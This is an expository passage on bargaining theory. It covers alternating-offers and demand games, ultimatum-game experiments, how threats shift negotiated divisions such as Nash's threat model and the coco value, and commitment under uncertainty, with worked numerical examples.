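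One extra round moves 90 units from A to B in the shortest games, and even after twenty rounds another one moves 12 units. Few negotiators know in advance exactly how many offers they will have time to make, and when they don't, the ultimatum game and its short extensions give no reliable prediction.

### Removing the last round

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied alternating offers without a last round. Let δ be the fraction of the total that survives each round, which is 0.9 in the example. Apart from the size of the total, the game looks the same to whichever agent is proposing, however many offers have failed before. Suppose, then, that the proposer always gets a fraction x of the current total. If B rejects A's first offer, B becomes the proposer and gets a fraction x of what is left, which is δx of the original total. A has to offer B that much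 and keeps the rest, so

x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

When δ is 0.9, A gets 52.6 units and B gets 47.4.

This derivation assumes that the proposer gets the same share in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give a short proof of this by Shaked and Sutton. Let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium, and m the smallest. B gets at most δM by refusing A's offer, so B accepts anything above that, and m is at least 1 − δM. B also gets at least δm by refusing, so M is at most 1 − δm. Subtracting the first bound from the second shows that M − m is at most δ(M − m). Since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

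A has a small advantage because the total shrinks before B can make a counteroffer. If it shrinks by only 1 percent each round, A gets 50.3 units. As the delay between offers approaches zero, the division approaches 50 each and it no longer matters who goes first.

Patience matters more than who makes the first offer. Suppose that each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent for A but only 5 percent for B. A then gets 34.5 units if it makes the first offer and 31.0 if B does. B loses less by waiting, so A has to offer more to make B accept now.

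If only A could make offers, the extra rounds would not help B. Binmore and his co-authors exclude such procedures because the agent making the offers would have all the bargaining power. In the alternating game, B gets a share because it can respond with an offer of its own.

### How the Nash division emerges

Rapid alternating offers lead to the Nash division, which links the bargaining procedure to the axioms behind Nash's rule. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved this in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, both for agents who want to settle quickly because they are impatient and for agents who want to do so because negotiations might break down.

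Suppose the total no longer shrinks, but each refusal carries a 10 percent chance that the negotiations end for good and both agents get nothing. B is risk-averse as before, with a payoff of ten times the square root of its units, so the Nash rule would give A 66.7 units.

In equilibrium, each agent's offer is just good enough for the other to accept. When A proposes, it asks for 70.1 units. When B proposes, it offers A 63.1 units, which is 90 percent of 70.1, because A would have a 90 percent chance of getting 70.1 by refusing. Similarly, B's payoff from A's proposal is 90 percent of its payoff from its own proposal.

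Moving from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's payoff by 0.9 and divides B's payoff by 0.9, so the product of their payoffs is about 3,833 under both proposals. The Nash division lies between the two proposals and has a slightly larger product, 3,849. If the breakdown risk falls to 1 percent, A asks for 67.0 units and B offers 66.3. As the risk approaches zero, both proposals approach the Nash division of 66.7 units for A.

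When one agent is more patient than the other, rapid offers lead to a weighted version of the Nash rule. In the example where A loses 10 percent to delay and B loses 5 percent, A's share approaches 32.7 units as offers come faster and value still falls at those two rates. The axioms gave no basis for choosing the weights, but here the weights follow from how quickly each agent loses value by waiting.

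These results make the Nash rule a reasonable prediction for negotiators who exchange offers quickly, but other procedures can lead to different divisions. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe one by Moulin that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. A and B first bid probabilities for the right to propose, and the higher bidder makes an offer. If the other agent rejects it and makes a counteroffer that the higher bidder accepts, a lottery puts the counteroffer into effect with the probability that the higher bidder bid. If the offer is rejected and no counteroffer takes effect, both get nothing.

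The winner of the auction has to offer the other agent a fraction of its ideal payoff equal to the winning bid. Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units, A can use all of them, B can use at most 50, and both bid two-thirds. If A wins, it has to offer B 33.3 units, and if B wins, it has to offer A 66.7. The division is the same either way, so neither agent gains by changing its bid. The three economists doubt that such an auction counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense, but it shows that agents could choose a procedure to get the division they prefer.

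### Where the prediction fails

Rubinstein's result depends on how delay hurts the agents. Suppose that each round costs A a fixed 1 unit and B a fixed 2 units, instead of a percentage of the total. If A makes the first offer, it gets all 100 units, but with the costs swapped it gets only 1. For every two rounds further ahead we look, the difference in costs shifts another unit to the agent with the lower cost, until the other has nothing left to give up. If the costs are equal, the game has many equilibria, and in some of them the agents reject offers before they settle.

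The result can also fail if the agents can divide the 100 units only in whole numbers. If less than 1 percent of the total disappears each round, Binmore and colleagues show that any division can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose both agents expect a division of 80 and 20, and A offers B only 19. B would lose less than 1 unit by waiting a round for the 20 it expects, so it rejects the offer. The same reasoning applies to every other division. They argue that real bargainers usually think about delay in coarser steps than they think about money, which would avoid the problem.

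In the alternating-offers game, an alternative outside the negotiation affects the division only if it is worth more than a party can already expect from bargaining. Suppose that the total shrinks by 10 percent each round and that B could refuse an offer, leave, and get 30 units elsewhere. B can already expect about 47 units, so A has no reason to believe that B would leave for 30. If the alternative were worth 60, A would have to offer 60 and keep 40. Economists who study wage negotiations often use such an alternative as the disagreement point, and the Nash rule would then give B 65 units when the alternative is worth 30.

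This holds when B can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer. Shaked studied markets where agents deal quickly by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. A can then announce that its offer is final. B believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so a version of the ultimatum becomes possible again.

The agents' behaviour during the negotiation can also matter. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the agents play a separate game that determines their payoffs in every round without an agreement. For example, a union might strike or keep working while talks continue. Busch and Wen found that the combined game can have several subgame-perfect equilibria. Shaked showed that when three agents take turns to propose, every division can be an equilibrium as long as at least half of the total survives each round.

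### Simultaneous demands

A and B could instead make their final demands at the same time. In this game, called the Nash demand game, both agents get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium.

In some equilibria, agents choose their demands at random. In one of Rasmusen's examples, each agent demands 30 units with a probability of three-sevenths and 70 units otherwise. About a third of the time, both demand 70 and get nothing. About 18 percent of the time, both demand 30 and leave 40 units unused. Each gets 30 units on average, although each could have had 50.

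Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, narrowed the possibilities by assuming that the agents are slightly unsure what is feasible. Suppose the total could be anything from 95 to 105, with totals near 100 the most likely and the probability falling steadily to zero at both ends. An agent that raises its demand gets more if the two demands turn out to be feasible, but makes that less likely. Both agents face the same risk, so the agent with the larger demand has more to lose.

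For example, suppose A demands 57.3 units and B demands 38.2. A slight increase in either demand would raise the risk of failure by about 2.1 percentage points per unit. For each unit added, either party would gain just under 1 unit on average from the larger demand, but A would lose about 1.2 units from the higher risk and B about 0.8. A would therefore do better to lower its demand, and B to raise its own. In the only equilibrium with a chance of agreement, each demands about 47.8, and these demands succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

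If the agents know only that the total is between 99 and 101, each demands about 49.5, and their demands approach 50 as the uncertainty disappears. If the agents differ in their attitudes to risk, their demands approach the Nash division. At that division, one more unit would raise each agent's payoff by the same percentage, so the same small risk of no deal would deter both from demanding more.

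Nash's argument requires some uncertainty and a chance of success that changes smoothly as the demands rise. If every total from 95 to 105 is equally likely, the risk starts abruptly once the demands exceed 95. Any two demands that add up to 95 then form an equilibrium, as long as neither is below 10. Uncertainty also doesn't remove the equilibria in which the agents never agree. If both demand 200, neither can get anything by changing only its own demand.

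The prediction changes again if the agents can wait. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes a 2004 model by Güth and co-authors that adds this option to Nash's game. The model has two equilibria without randomisation, and in each, one agent gets almost everything.

Rasmusen reaches an equal split without asking the agents to name a share. In his model, each agent chooses how tough to be. Being tougher gets an agent a larger share if the negotiations succeed, but makes failure more likely. The agent with the larger share loses more from a failure, so it has less reason to be tough, and in equilibrium both get half. In his first example, the negotiations still fail half the time, leaving each agent with 25 of the 100 units on average. If the risk of failure stays low at first and then rises steeply as the agents get tougher, failure can become as rare as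 we like. The split is therefore equal however often the negotiations fail, but more frequent failure lowers the agents' average payoffs.

### How people play the ultimatum game

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) tested the ultimatum game with sums of up to 10 German marks. Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* summarises the results of 21 games between inexperienced players. Proposers offered 37 percent of the money on average, and 7 of the 21 offered half. A week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent and only 2 proposers offered half. Responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

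With experience, the proposers moved a little closer to the predicted offer of almost nothing, but the responders still turned down money. The exact percentages mean little with only 21 games in each round, but the general pattern has held up in later experiments. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a review by Güth and Kocher, which reports that offers average between 40 and 50 percent and that responders are very likely to reject offers of 20 percent or less.

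A selfish proposer may make a large offer to avoid rejection, so a large offer does not show that the proposer is generous. Suppose A proposes how to divide 100 units with B, who would reject an offer of 20 half the time but would always accept 40. A would get 40 units on average by offering 20, and 60 by offering 40. An entirely selfish A would therefore make the larger offer if it understood how B was likely to respond.

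The sums in the 1982 experiment were also small. A responder who rejected a fifth of 10 marks gave up 2 marks, but might still accept a fifth of a year's salary, so these rejection rates may not apply to negotiations where much more is at stake.

### What happens when responders can commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested whether visible commitments reverse the division. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and assigned each to one of three versions of the game. Players kept the same role for 16 rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In each round, a pair had 12 euros to divide in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the pair gained 10 euros by agreeing.

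In the standard version, the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In the second, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not lower it afterwards. In the third, both players made binding commitments at the same time, and the proposer then had to make an offer consistent with them.

If the players care only about money, the proposer should take all 12 euros in the standard version. A responder with a visible commitment should insist on 10 euros and leave the proposer with the 2 it could get anyway. The predicted division is the same when both players can commit. The proposer can wait to see the responder's commitment and match it, whereas making its own commitment risks making an agreement impossible.

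The responders committed to about 6.4 euros on average, and none insisted on 10. Proposers in the standard version were greedier, asking for 10 euros or more 39 times, although only seven people made those demands. When both players could commit, nearly all of them eventually chose 5 or 6 euros, and the proposers committed as often as the responders.

Responders gained from being able to commit. By the last rounds, they earned between 2.3 and 2.4 euros more than in the standard version, while proposers' payoffs were not significantly different. Most of the responders' gain therefore came from reaching agreements that players in the standard version missed. Agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit and 26 points more likely when both could.

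These late results are less certain than one might expect from the number of decisions. Each version had only three groups of 32 students, and players learned from others in their group, so their later choices were not independent. But the responders' commitments already exceeded the hidden minimums in the first round, before anyone had learned from earlier games.

The commitments in this experiment were certain to succeed, and nobody could revoke them. Real commitments are often weaker. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and co-authors in which responders chose a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the minimum credible, but many responders chose a smaller penalty. In an earlier experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, players benefited from sending a delegate to negotiate for them when the other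 side could see the delegate's incentives.

### What rejections reveal about motives

If B understands the game and rejects 20 units, it prefers no deal, even though it gets fewer units that way. Backward induction can predict this rejection if we change B's payoffs. Suppose B's payoff is the number of units it receives minus half of A's lead. An offer of 20 would put A 60 units ahead, so B's payoff would be 20 − 30 = −10, and B would reject the offer because no deal gives it 0. B would be indifferent at 25. If A cared only about its own units, it would then offer just over 25, and B would need no deposit to make its refusal of lower offers credible.

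But we cannot tell from a rejection why B prefers no deal. B might dislike being behind, want to punish A for a greedy offer, or object to a game in which A had all the choices. B might also be following a habit from ordinary life, where people who refuse bad offers can earn a useful reputation. An agent that cares only about units would behave the same way if it had bound itself to reject low offers, or some proportion of them.

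The Jena experiment separates some of these explanations. In the standard version, the proposer could not see the responder's minimum and the two never met again, so a high minimum could not win the responder a better offer from that proposer, then or later. Even so, the minimums were still about 4 euros near the end. They were more than 2 euros higher when the proposer could see them. Responders seem to have been willing to lose some money rather than accept a low offer, and to have understood that a high minimum could win them a better one if the proposer saw it.

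Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a dislike of unequal payoffs cannot explain their results on its own. When only the responder could commit, responders asked for less than proposers did in the standard version, although both had almost the same opportunity to take the gains. Mistakes do not fully explain the results either, because a model of error-prone players predicts lower commitments from proposers than from responders when both can commit.

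They favour two other explanations. Players may respond to whether the other side has left them good options, or they may want both sides to have similar opportunities. Players who reasoned about equal rights in a questionnaire after the game had also tended to bargain as the second explanation predicts. This is a correlation, and the authors consider both explanations consistent with the evidence.

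Knowing why B rejects low offers helps A predict what B will do when the stakes change. If B rejects them out of resentment, it might accept 20 percent once that amounts to a large sum. If B has instead made a deposit that it forfeits by accepting a low offer, it will refuse as long as the deposit exceeds what it could gain by accepting.

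## How threats change a negotiated division

So far, the disagreement point has been fixed, and the agents have bargained over the gains above it. If A can harm B, they can also compete over the disagreement point itself. The worse B would fare without a deal, the smaller the share it will settle for.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who distinguish fixed threats from variable threats. Threats are fixed if the situation alone determines what happens without an agreement. For example, a shopper in a bazaar who can't agree on a price walks to the next stall. Threats are variable if each side can choose between several ways to retaliate and commit to one.

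### Nash's model with threats

In his 1953 paper, Nash extended his bargaining model to variable threats. Each agent first commits to what it will do if negotiations fail. Nash called this commitment a threat even if it harms nobody, but we will call it a fallback and keep "threat" for harmful ones. The two fallbacks determine the disagreement point, and the agents then divide the gains by the Nash rule. Each agent chooses its fallback knowing this.

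Suppose that each agent's payoff equals its units, and that the agents can transfer units to each other, including units they already own. If A gets x of the 100 units, B gets 100 − x, and the Nash rule maximises

(x − dA)(100 − x − dB).

The two factors always add up to 100 − dA − dB, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives A's share:

x = (100 + dA − dB)/2.

A's share therefore depends on dA − dB, its lead over B at the disagreement point. Each extra unit of lead adds half a unit to A's share. A chooses its fallback to make the lead as large as possible, and B chooses its fallback to make the lead as small as possible. This contest is zero-sum, so it has a single value if both play as well as they can, and the model predicts one division.

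In the basic example, suppose A can make B lose 40 units by losing 10 itself. If A commits to doing so whenever negotiations fail, the disagreement point is (−10, −40). The Nash rule still divides the gains equally, leaving each agent 75 units better off than at the disagreement point, so A gets 65 units and B gets 35. A receives 15 more units than it would if it could not make this threat.

This threat works because carrying it out would hurt B more than A. If A would instead lose 40 units and B only 10, the disagreement point would be (−40, −10) and A's share would fall to 35, so A would do better not to make the threat. In the earlier extortion example, A's own loss didn't matter because A's threat came with a fixed demand that B could only accept or refuse. Here the agents bargain over how much B will give up to avoid the harm, and A wants to avoid it too.

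Like the extortion threat, this one has to be binding. If B expects A to back down, the disagreement point is (0, 0) again and A gets 50. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to agents who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting than in Nash's one-off negotiation.

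### When both sides make threats

Now suppose that B can also impose a loss of 40 on A at a cost of 10. If both carry out their threats, each loses 50 units, so the disagreement point is (−50, −50) and the division returns to 50 each. If either agent dropped its threat while the other kept its own, the agent without a threat would get only 35.

Mutual threats cause no loss if negotiations always succeed. The last column of the table shows what the agents can expect if one negotiation in ten fails.

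| Who threatens | Disagreement point | Division | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (0, 0) | 50 / 50 | 45 / 45 |
| Only A | (−10, −40) | 65 / 35 | 57.5 / 27.5 |
| Both | (−50, −50) | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 |

When both agents make threats, each expects 40 units, compared with 45 if neither does. Yet each does better by threatening, whatever the other does. If B makes no threat, A can raise its expected payoff from 45 to 57.5 by making one. If B makes a threat, A can raise its expected payoff from 27.5 to 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. With these numbers, an agent would do better without a threat only if negotiations failed more than 60 percent of the time.

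The calculation assumes that threats don't affect how often negotiations fail. Threats might make failure more likely by provoking anger, or less likely by giving both sides more to lose. Mutual threats would have to cut the failure rate from 10 percent to 5 percent to leave the agents as well off as they were without threats.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give a formula for dividing the gains in any two-player game with side payments. They call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. It starts from half of the largest total that the players could produce together. To this it adds or subtracts half the value of a contest in which each player tries to maximise its lead over the other:

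A's coco value = (largest joint total + A's lead in the contest)/2.

B's coco value is the same with a minus sign before A's lead.

In one example, two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. A earns $3 per customer and B earns $1. If both choose the same place, they share the customers equally. They earn the most together, $680, if A takes the beach and B the airport. If each instead tries to maximize its own earnings minus the other's, both go to the beach, where A earns $300 and B earns $100. The coco value divides the $680 so that A keeps this $200 lead, which gives A $440 and B $240. To reach this division, A earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to B, who earns $80 at the airport.

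Neither seller has threatened the other here, since both would go to the beach anyway if they had no agreement. The formula measures what each could earn in ordinary competition, and most people would probably accept that as a starting point for a deal.

But the formula treats deliberate harm the same way. When only A can destroy B's units, the largest joint total is 100 and A's lead in the contest is −10 − (−40) = 30. The coco value is therefore (65, 35), as in Nash's model. If neither agent can harm the other, it is (50, 50), the result *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) gives for the game in which both agents demand a share of 100 units.

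Switching to the Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule would not help B. When agents can transfer units one for one, both rules split the gains above the disagreement point equally, so A still gets 65. Kalai and Kalai show that the main earlier solutions with variable threats all lead to the coco value in such games.

The reward is larger if A loses nothing by causing the harm. Diffractor's blog post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives the example of an option that A doesn't care about but B would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the coco value, A can demand $500 for not using it. Agents who expect to divide gains this way therefore have a reason to invent worse harms, even if they never intend to carry them out.

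The same happens in larger groups. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) describes a value for any number of players, based on contests between each possible team and everyone else. With two players, it matches the coco value. Suppose A, B and C can share 90 units if all three agree, and A can impose a loss of 40 on either of the others at a cost of 10. A comes out 30 ahead of the other two if it acts alone, and any pair that includes A comes out 30 ahead of the third player. All three together get 90. A's share is the average of these three numbers, 50 units, and B and C get 20 each.

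### Why the coco value rewards harm

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only value that satisfies a short list of axioms. One is efficiency, and another requires that adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs raise its value by the same constant. If one agent's payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome, its value must be at least as high. Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones must change nothing. Finally, monotonicity in actions, the axiom that leads to rewards for harm, requires that an agent never do worse because it has more actions available.

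Applying the proof to the basic example shows why. Suppose B gets a new button that gives A 65 units and B 35, whatever A does. By monotonicity, the button can't make B worse off. The largest joint total is still 100, so the button can't make A better off.

By monotonicity again, removing all of A's actions except destroying B's units can't make A better off. B can press the button or suffer the loss, and A ends up 30 units ahead either way. The axioms about added constants and higher payoffs then require A's value to be at least 30 above B's. Since efficiency requires the two values to add up to 100, A gets at least 65. A must therefore also get at least 65 in the original game, where it has all its actions and B has no button. The same argument from B's side shows that B gets at least 35, so the division must be exactly 65 and 35.

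Diffractor objects to the step that removes A's other actions. B might concede a lot to someone who couldn't help harming it, but that doesn't mean B should concede as much to someone who could choose not to. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If A's car has no steering wheel, B has to swerve. If A gets a steering wheel, B can demand that A swerve some of the time, so the extra option hurts A. An army that burns its bridges relies on the same effect.

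A commenter on Diffractor's post replies that A could still choose to drive straight whenever bargaining breaks down, so having a steering wheel would not make it worse off. This works only if A can commit to that policy and B knows about it. The axiom is therefore more plausible for agents with reliable commitment devices.

Kalai and Kalai defend monotonicity from an arbitrator's point of view. An arbitrator can achieve the largest total only if the agents reveal what they can do, so it makes sense to reward them for revealing it, or at least not to punish them. In one of their examples, A can give up $1 to provide B with $3. Under the coco value, A does this and B pays A $2, so each ends up with $1. If A gained nothing from this option, A would have no reason to reveal it.

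This is a good reason to reward productive options, but the axiom applies equally to destructive ones. A receives $1 for being able to create value for B and 15 units for being able to destroy what B has. A rule that doesn't reward threats has to drop or narrow the axiom.

### How much arming each rule encourages

The examples so far assume that A already has the power to harm B. In practice, agents often have to pay for that power, whether by buying weapons, hiring lawyers or lobbying officials. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) examines which bargaining rule leads agents to waste the least on such preparations.

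In their model, two agents claim the same piece of land. Each divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. Making more guns raises an agent's chance of winning the land in a fight, and so improves its disagreement payoff, but leaves less labour for production. After arming, the agents divide the land by a rule they already know.

Anbarci and colleagues compare the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules with the equal-sacrifice rule, under which each agent falls short of its ideal payoff by the same amount. These rules respond differently to threats if agents value additional land less the more they have.

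Suppose each agent's payoff is ten times the square root of the number of units it receives, and fighting over the 100 units would give each an expected payoff of 30. All the rules then give each agent 50 units. Now suppose A arms itself, which raises its disagreement payoff to 40 and lowers B's to 20. If we ignore the cost of the guns, the rules divide the 100 units as follows.

| Rule | A's units | B's units |
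|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 64.0 | 36.0 |
| Nash | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 58.1 | 41.9 |
| Equal sacrifice | 54.5 | 45.5 |

A gains 14 units from the same guns under the egalitarian rule but only 4.5 under equal sacrifice. The egalitarian rule starts from the disagreement payoffs, while under equal sacrifice A's guns help it only by changing the two ideal payoffs. For example, B's ideal payoff falls when A needs more to prefer a deal to a fight.

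For two identical agents, Anbarci and colleagues prove that the egalitarian rule leads to the most arming, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to less, and the equal-sacrifice rule to the least. Each agent gets half the land under every rule, so arming only reduces production. Both agents are therefore best off under equal sacrifice. The economists could not derive a result for the Nash rule, but in their simulations it behaved much like the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

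When the agents differ, the choice of rule also affects who gets more, and an agent might prefer a wasteful rule that gives it a larger share. In simulations, equal sacrifice remained better for both agents unless their differences were so large that no rule was best for both.

Anbarci and colleagues suggest that public statements against threats can serve a practical purpose, even when they come from governments that continue to arm. If such statements help maintain a norm of giving threats little weight, each side gains less from its weapons and buys fewer of them. The argument is theoretical, and they don't test whether such norms reduce real military spending.

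### An experiment with a destructive option

Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested how people bargain when one side can do serious damage. They paired 742 online participants, changing the pairs every round. Each pair had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens and could communicate only by exchanging proposals. Pairs could agree on any division except 50 each, which the researchers excluded so that participants would have to bargain.

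Everyone played 11 rounds with different disagreement payoffs, which ranged from 30 to 60 tokens per player. An agreement would increase the pair's total in five rounds, leave it unchanged in three, and reduce it in the other three.

In the baseline version, both players received their disagreement payoffs if the negotiation failed. In the "Nuke" version, B could respond to a failure by reducing A's payoff to 0 and its own to 9. In the "Threat" version, B had to activate this option before using it, and A saw a flashing warning if B activated it during the negotiation. Because B could not commit to using the option in either version, and using it always cost B tokens, the option should have made no difference if both players cared only about their earnings.

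15 percent of the B-players used the option at least once. After a failed negotiation, they were more likely to use it if A had a high disagreement payoff and B a low one, so that A lost more from the damage and B lost less. When asked why, B-players most often mentioned retaliation, curiosity and anger.

The option made agreements more common only when they would reduce the total. In those cases, the agreement rate rose from the baseline by 10 percentage points in the Nuke version and 24 in the Threat version, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The rate stayed about the same when an agreement would increase the total. A-players seem to have accepted bad deals because they feared what B might do if they refused.

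In the Nuke version, A-players earned 2.5 tokens less per round than in the baseline. B-players got better terms when they reached an agreement, but they lost these gains because they also agreed to bad deals and sometimes used the option. Their overall earnings fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 tokens. Heinicke and colleagues also measured efficiency by comparing the total with an agreement to the total without one, scoring the worse as 0 percent and the better as 100 percent. Efficiency was 84 percent in the baseline, 57 percent in the Nuke version and 53 percent in the Threat version.

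The threat did help B in some cases, though the averages don't show it. When A's disagreement payoff was 60 and B's was 30, B earned 6.7 tokens more in the Threat version than in the baseline, while A earned 9.8 less. Nash's formula also predicts a gain for B in this case, from 35 tokens without the threat option to 54.5 if B could commit to using it. With the disagreement payoffs reversed, the formula predicts a loss for B, from 65 tokens to 54.5, and B-players did earn slightly less than in the baseline.

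The experiment does not directly test Nash's model, because B could not make a binding threat. The participants were also inexperienced, earned only about $7 on average and had no reputation to protect. But the results cast doubt on the hope that the prospect of severe damage makes useful agreements more likely. They also suggest that people fear a threat even when carrying it out would be irrational, since participants overestimated how often B-players would use the option.

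### Must a rule reflect power?

One defence of rules that reward threats is that powerful agents would reject anything else. Esteban and Sákovics (2008) develop a version of this argument, which they trace to Thomas Hobbes, in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*. They argue that all sides will accept an agreement only if it at least partly reflects the distribution of power.

In their example, two siblings inherit 10 euros. If they went to court, 7 euros would go on legal fees, the stronger sibling, who has the better lawyer, would get 2, and the weaker one 1. Both would therefore agree to divide these 3 euros as the court would and argue only about the other 7. A dispute over the 7 euros would again give the stronger sibling twice as much as the weaker one, so they can settle part of that sum in the same way. If they continue until nothing is left, the stronger sibling ends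 up with 6.67 euros and the weaker one with 3.33. The Nash rule would give them 5.50 and 4.50, so power matters even more in this theory than in Nash's.

The stronger sibling would get 2 euros by going to court, so they would be right to reject an offer of 1. Similarly, if A could seize 60 of the 100 units but would lose 5 of them doing so, it would refuse any share below 55, and a rule that gave it less would fail.

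But when A can only destroy B's units, carrying out the threat leaves A at −10. Without a binding commitment, A would rather accept 50 units, or even 5, than get nothing. A rule can therefore ignore this power to harm and still give A a reason to agree, so the defence is much weaker for the power to harm than for the power to take.

Before the negotiation begins, A might still bind itself to carry out the threat. It would then have a real reason to reject low offers, but it would have committed only because it expected B to give in. Diffractor similarly argues that agents choose fallbacks like the disagreement point behind the coco value because they expect the other side to give in, and that they would regret those choices if negotiations started to fail. If A knew that B would never concede more because of a threat, it would have no reason to commit to one.

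Another commenter on the post suggests basing the disagreement point on what would actually happen if bargaining failed. For example, if A would carry out its threat only one time in ten, the disagreement point would be (−1, −4) on average, and A would get 51.5 units instead of 65. But agents who always reach an agreement never find out what would have happened without one, and A has an incentive to exaggerate how likely it is to carry out its threat.

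Even a rule that ignored harm completely would not stop A from committing to a greedy demand, such as the 90 units in the earlier deposit example.

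## When both sides commit to demands first

If A and B both bind themselves to greedy demands, no deal is possible. Schelling argued informally that this could explain why rational negotiators sometimes fail to agree. Crawford (1982) built the first formal model of this idea in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*.

In Crawford's model, an agent that tries to commit can't be sure the commitment will hold. For example, union leaders may vow to reject any raise below 5 percent without knowing whether their members would punish them for accepting less.

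### A worked case

Suppose A and B simultaneously decide whether to try to commit to demanding 80 of the 100 units. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other. If both agents succeed, there is no deal and each gets 0. If only one succeeds, that agent gets 80 and the other gets 20. If neither succeeds, or neither tries, they settle on 50 each.

If B doesn't try, A can expect 50 + 30q by trying, which is always more than 50. If B does try, A can expect 50 − 30q by staying flexible and 50 − 50q² by trying as well. Trying is therefore better when 50q² is less than 30q, that is, when q is below 0.6.

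The table shows what A and B can expect when q is 0.5.

| | B tries | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A tries | 37.5 / 37.5 | 65 / 35 |
| A stays flexible | 35 / 65 | 50 / 50 |

Each agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try, and each expects 37.5 units instead of 50. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Together they lose 25 units on average, because both commitments hold at once a quarter of the time.

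When commitments are more reliable, an agent can do better by staying flexible if it expects the other to try to commit. At q = 0.8, it would get 26 units on average by staying flexible and 18 by trying to commit too. In two of the equilibria, only one agent tries to commit, so there is never an impasse, but each agent would rather be the one that tries. In the third equilibrium, each agent tries three-quarters of the time, and they reach an impasse 36 percent of the time.

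### When agents choose whether to back down

The worked case assumes that an agent has to compromise when its commitment fails, but in Crawford's model it can choose. Both agents first announce their demands. If these are incompatible, each agent privately learns its own cost of backing down, and both then decide at the same time whether to stick to their demand or accept the other's offer. In the version Crawford solved, this cost is either zero or more than the whole amount at stake, and q is the probability of the high cost.

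An agent with the high cost of backing down always sticks to its demand, but an agent that could back down for free might stick too. In the worked case with q = 0.5, suppose B has demanded 80 and will back down if it can do so for free. If A can back down for free, it expects 35 units from backing down and 40 from sticking. A would therefore stick, so the agents would not compromise on 50 as we assumed.

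Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) studies a version in which agents who both back down meet halfway between their demands. An earlier draft of the paper constructs an equilibrium in which each agent demands 50(1 + q) units, or 75 when q is 0.5. An agent that can back down for free then expects 37.5 units whether it backs down or sticks. If A demanded more than 75, B would stick even when it could back down for free, and A would expect only 12.5.

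| Probability that backing down is too costly | Each agent's demand | Chance of impasse | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 1% | 49.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90% | 95 | 81% | 9.5 |

Dutta proves that an equilibrium with this risk of impasse exists for any q between 0 and 1. When q is below 0.5, every equilibrium carries some risk. Suppose q is 0.4 and both agents plan to demand 50. If A instead demands 75, both sides will stick to their demands 16 percent of the time, but A still expects 52.5 units because B often gives way. A therefore gains by raising its demand, so the safe agreement is not an equilibrium.

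Crawford found a similar pattern in his own version. Efficient equilibria typically exist if commitments are likely to be hard to back out of, but every equilibrium risks an impasse if this is unlikely enough. Weak commitment devices therefore cause fewer impasses than strong ones can, but they make impasses harder to rule out.

### Costly attempts and forced compromise

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) return to the assumption that an agent whose commitment fails has to back down. They also let agents choose their demands and add a small cost for trying to commit. In their model, as Dutta explains, the chance that a commitment holds doesn't depend on how much the agent demands, so asking for more carries no extra risk. Both agents therefore demand everything.

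Raising the demand in the worked case from 80 to 100 shows why. If B tries to commit and q is 0.5, A expects 25 units from staying flexible and 37.5 from trying to commit, so A will try if the attempt costs less than 12.5 units. Both agents then try, and the chance of an impasse is q².

When q is 0.99, trying to commit is worth only about half a unit to an agent that expects the other to try. If commitments never fail, trying is worth nothing to that agent, so even a tiny cost would deter it. The other agent can then take everything without a conflict. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, mutual attempts may be unavoidable when agents can try to commit only before negotiations start and the attempts might fail.

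Dutta doubts that anything would force an agent to back down. A high cost of backing down can force an agent to stick to its demand, but a low cost only makes backing down possible. If both agents have demanded everything and A is about to back down, B has every reason to stick to its demand.

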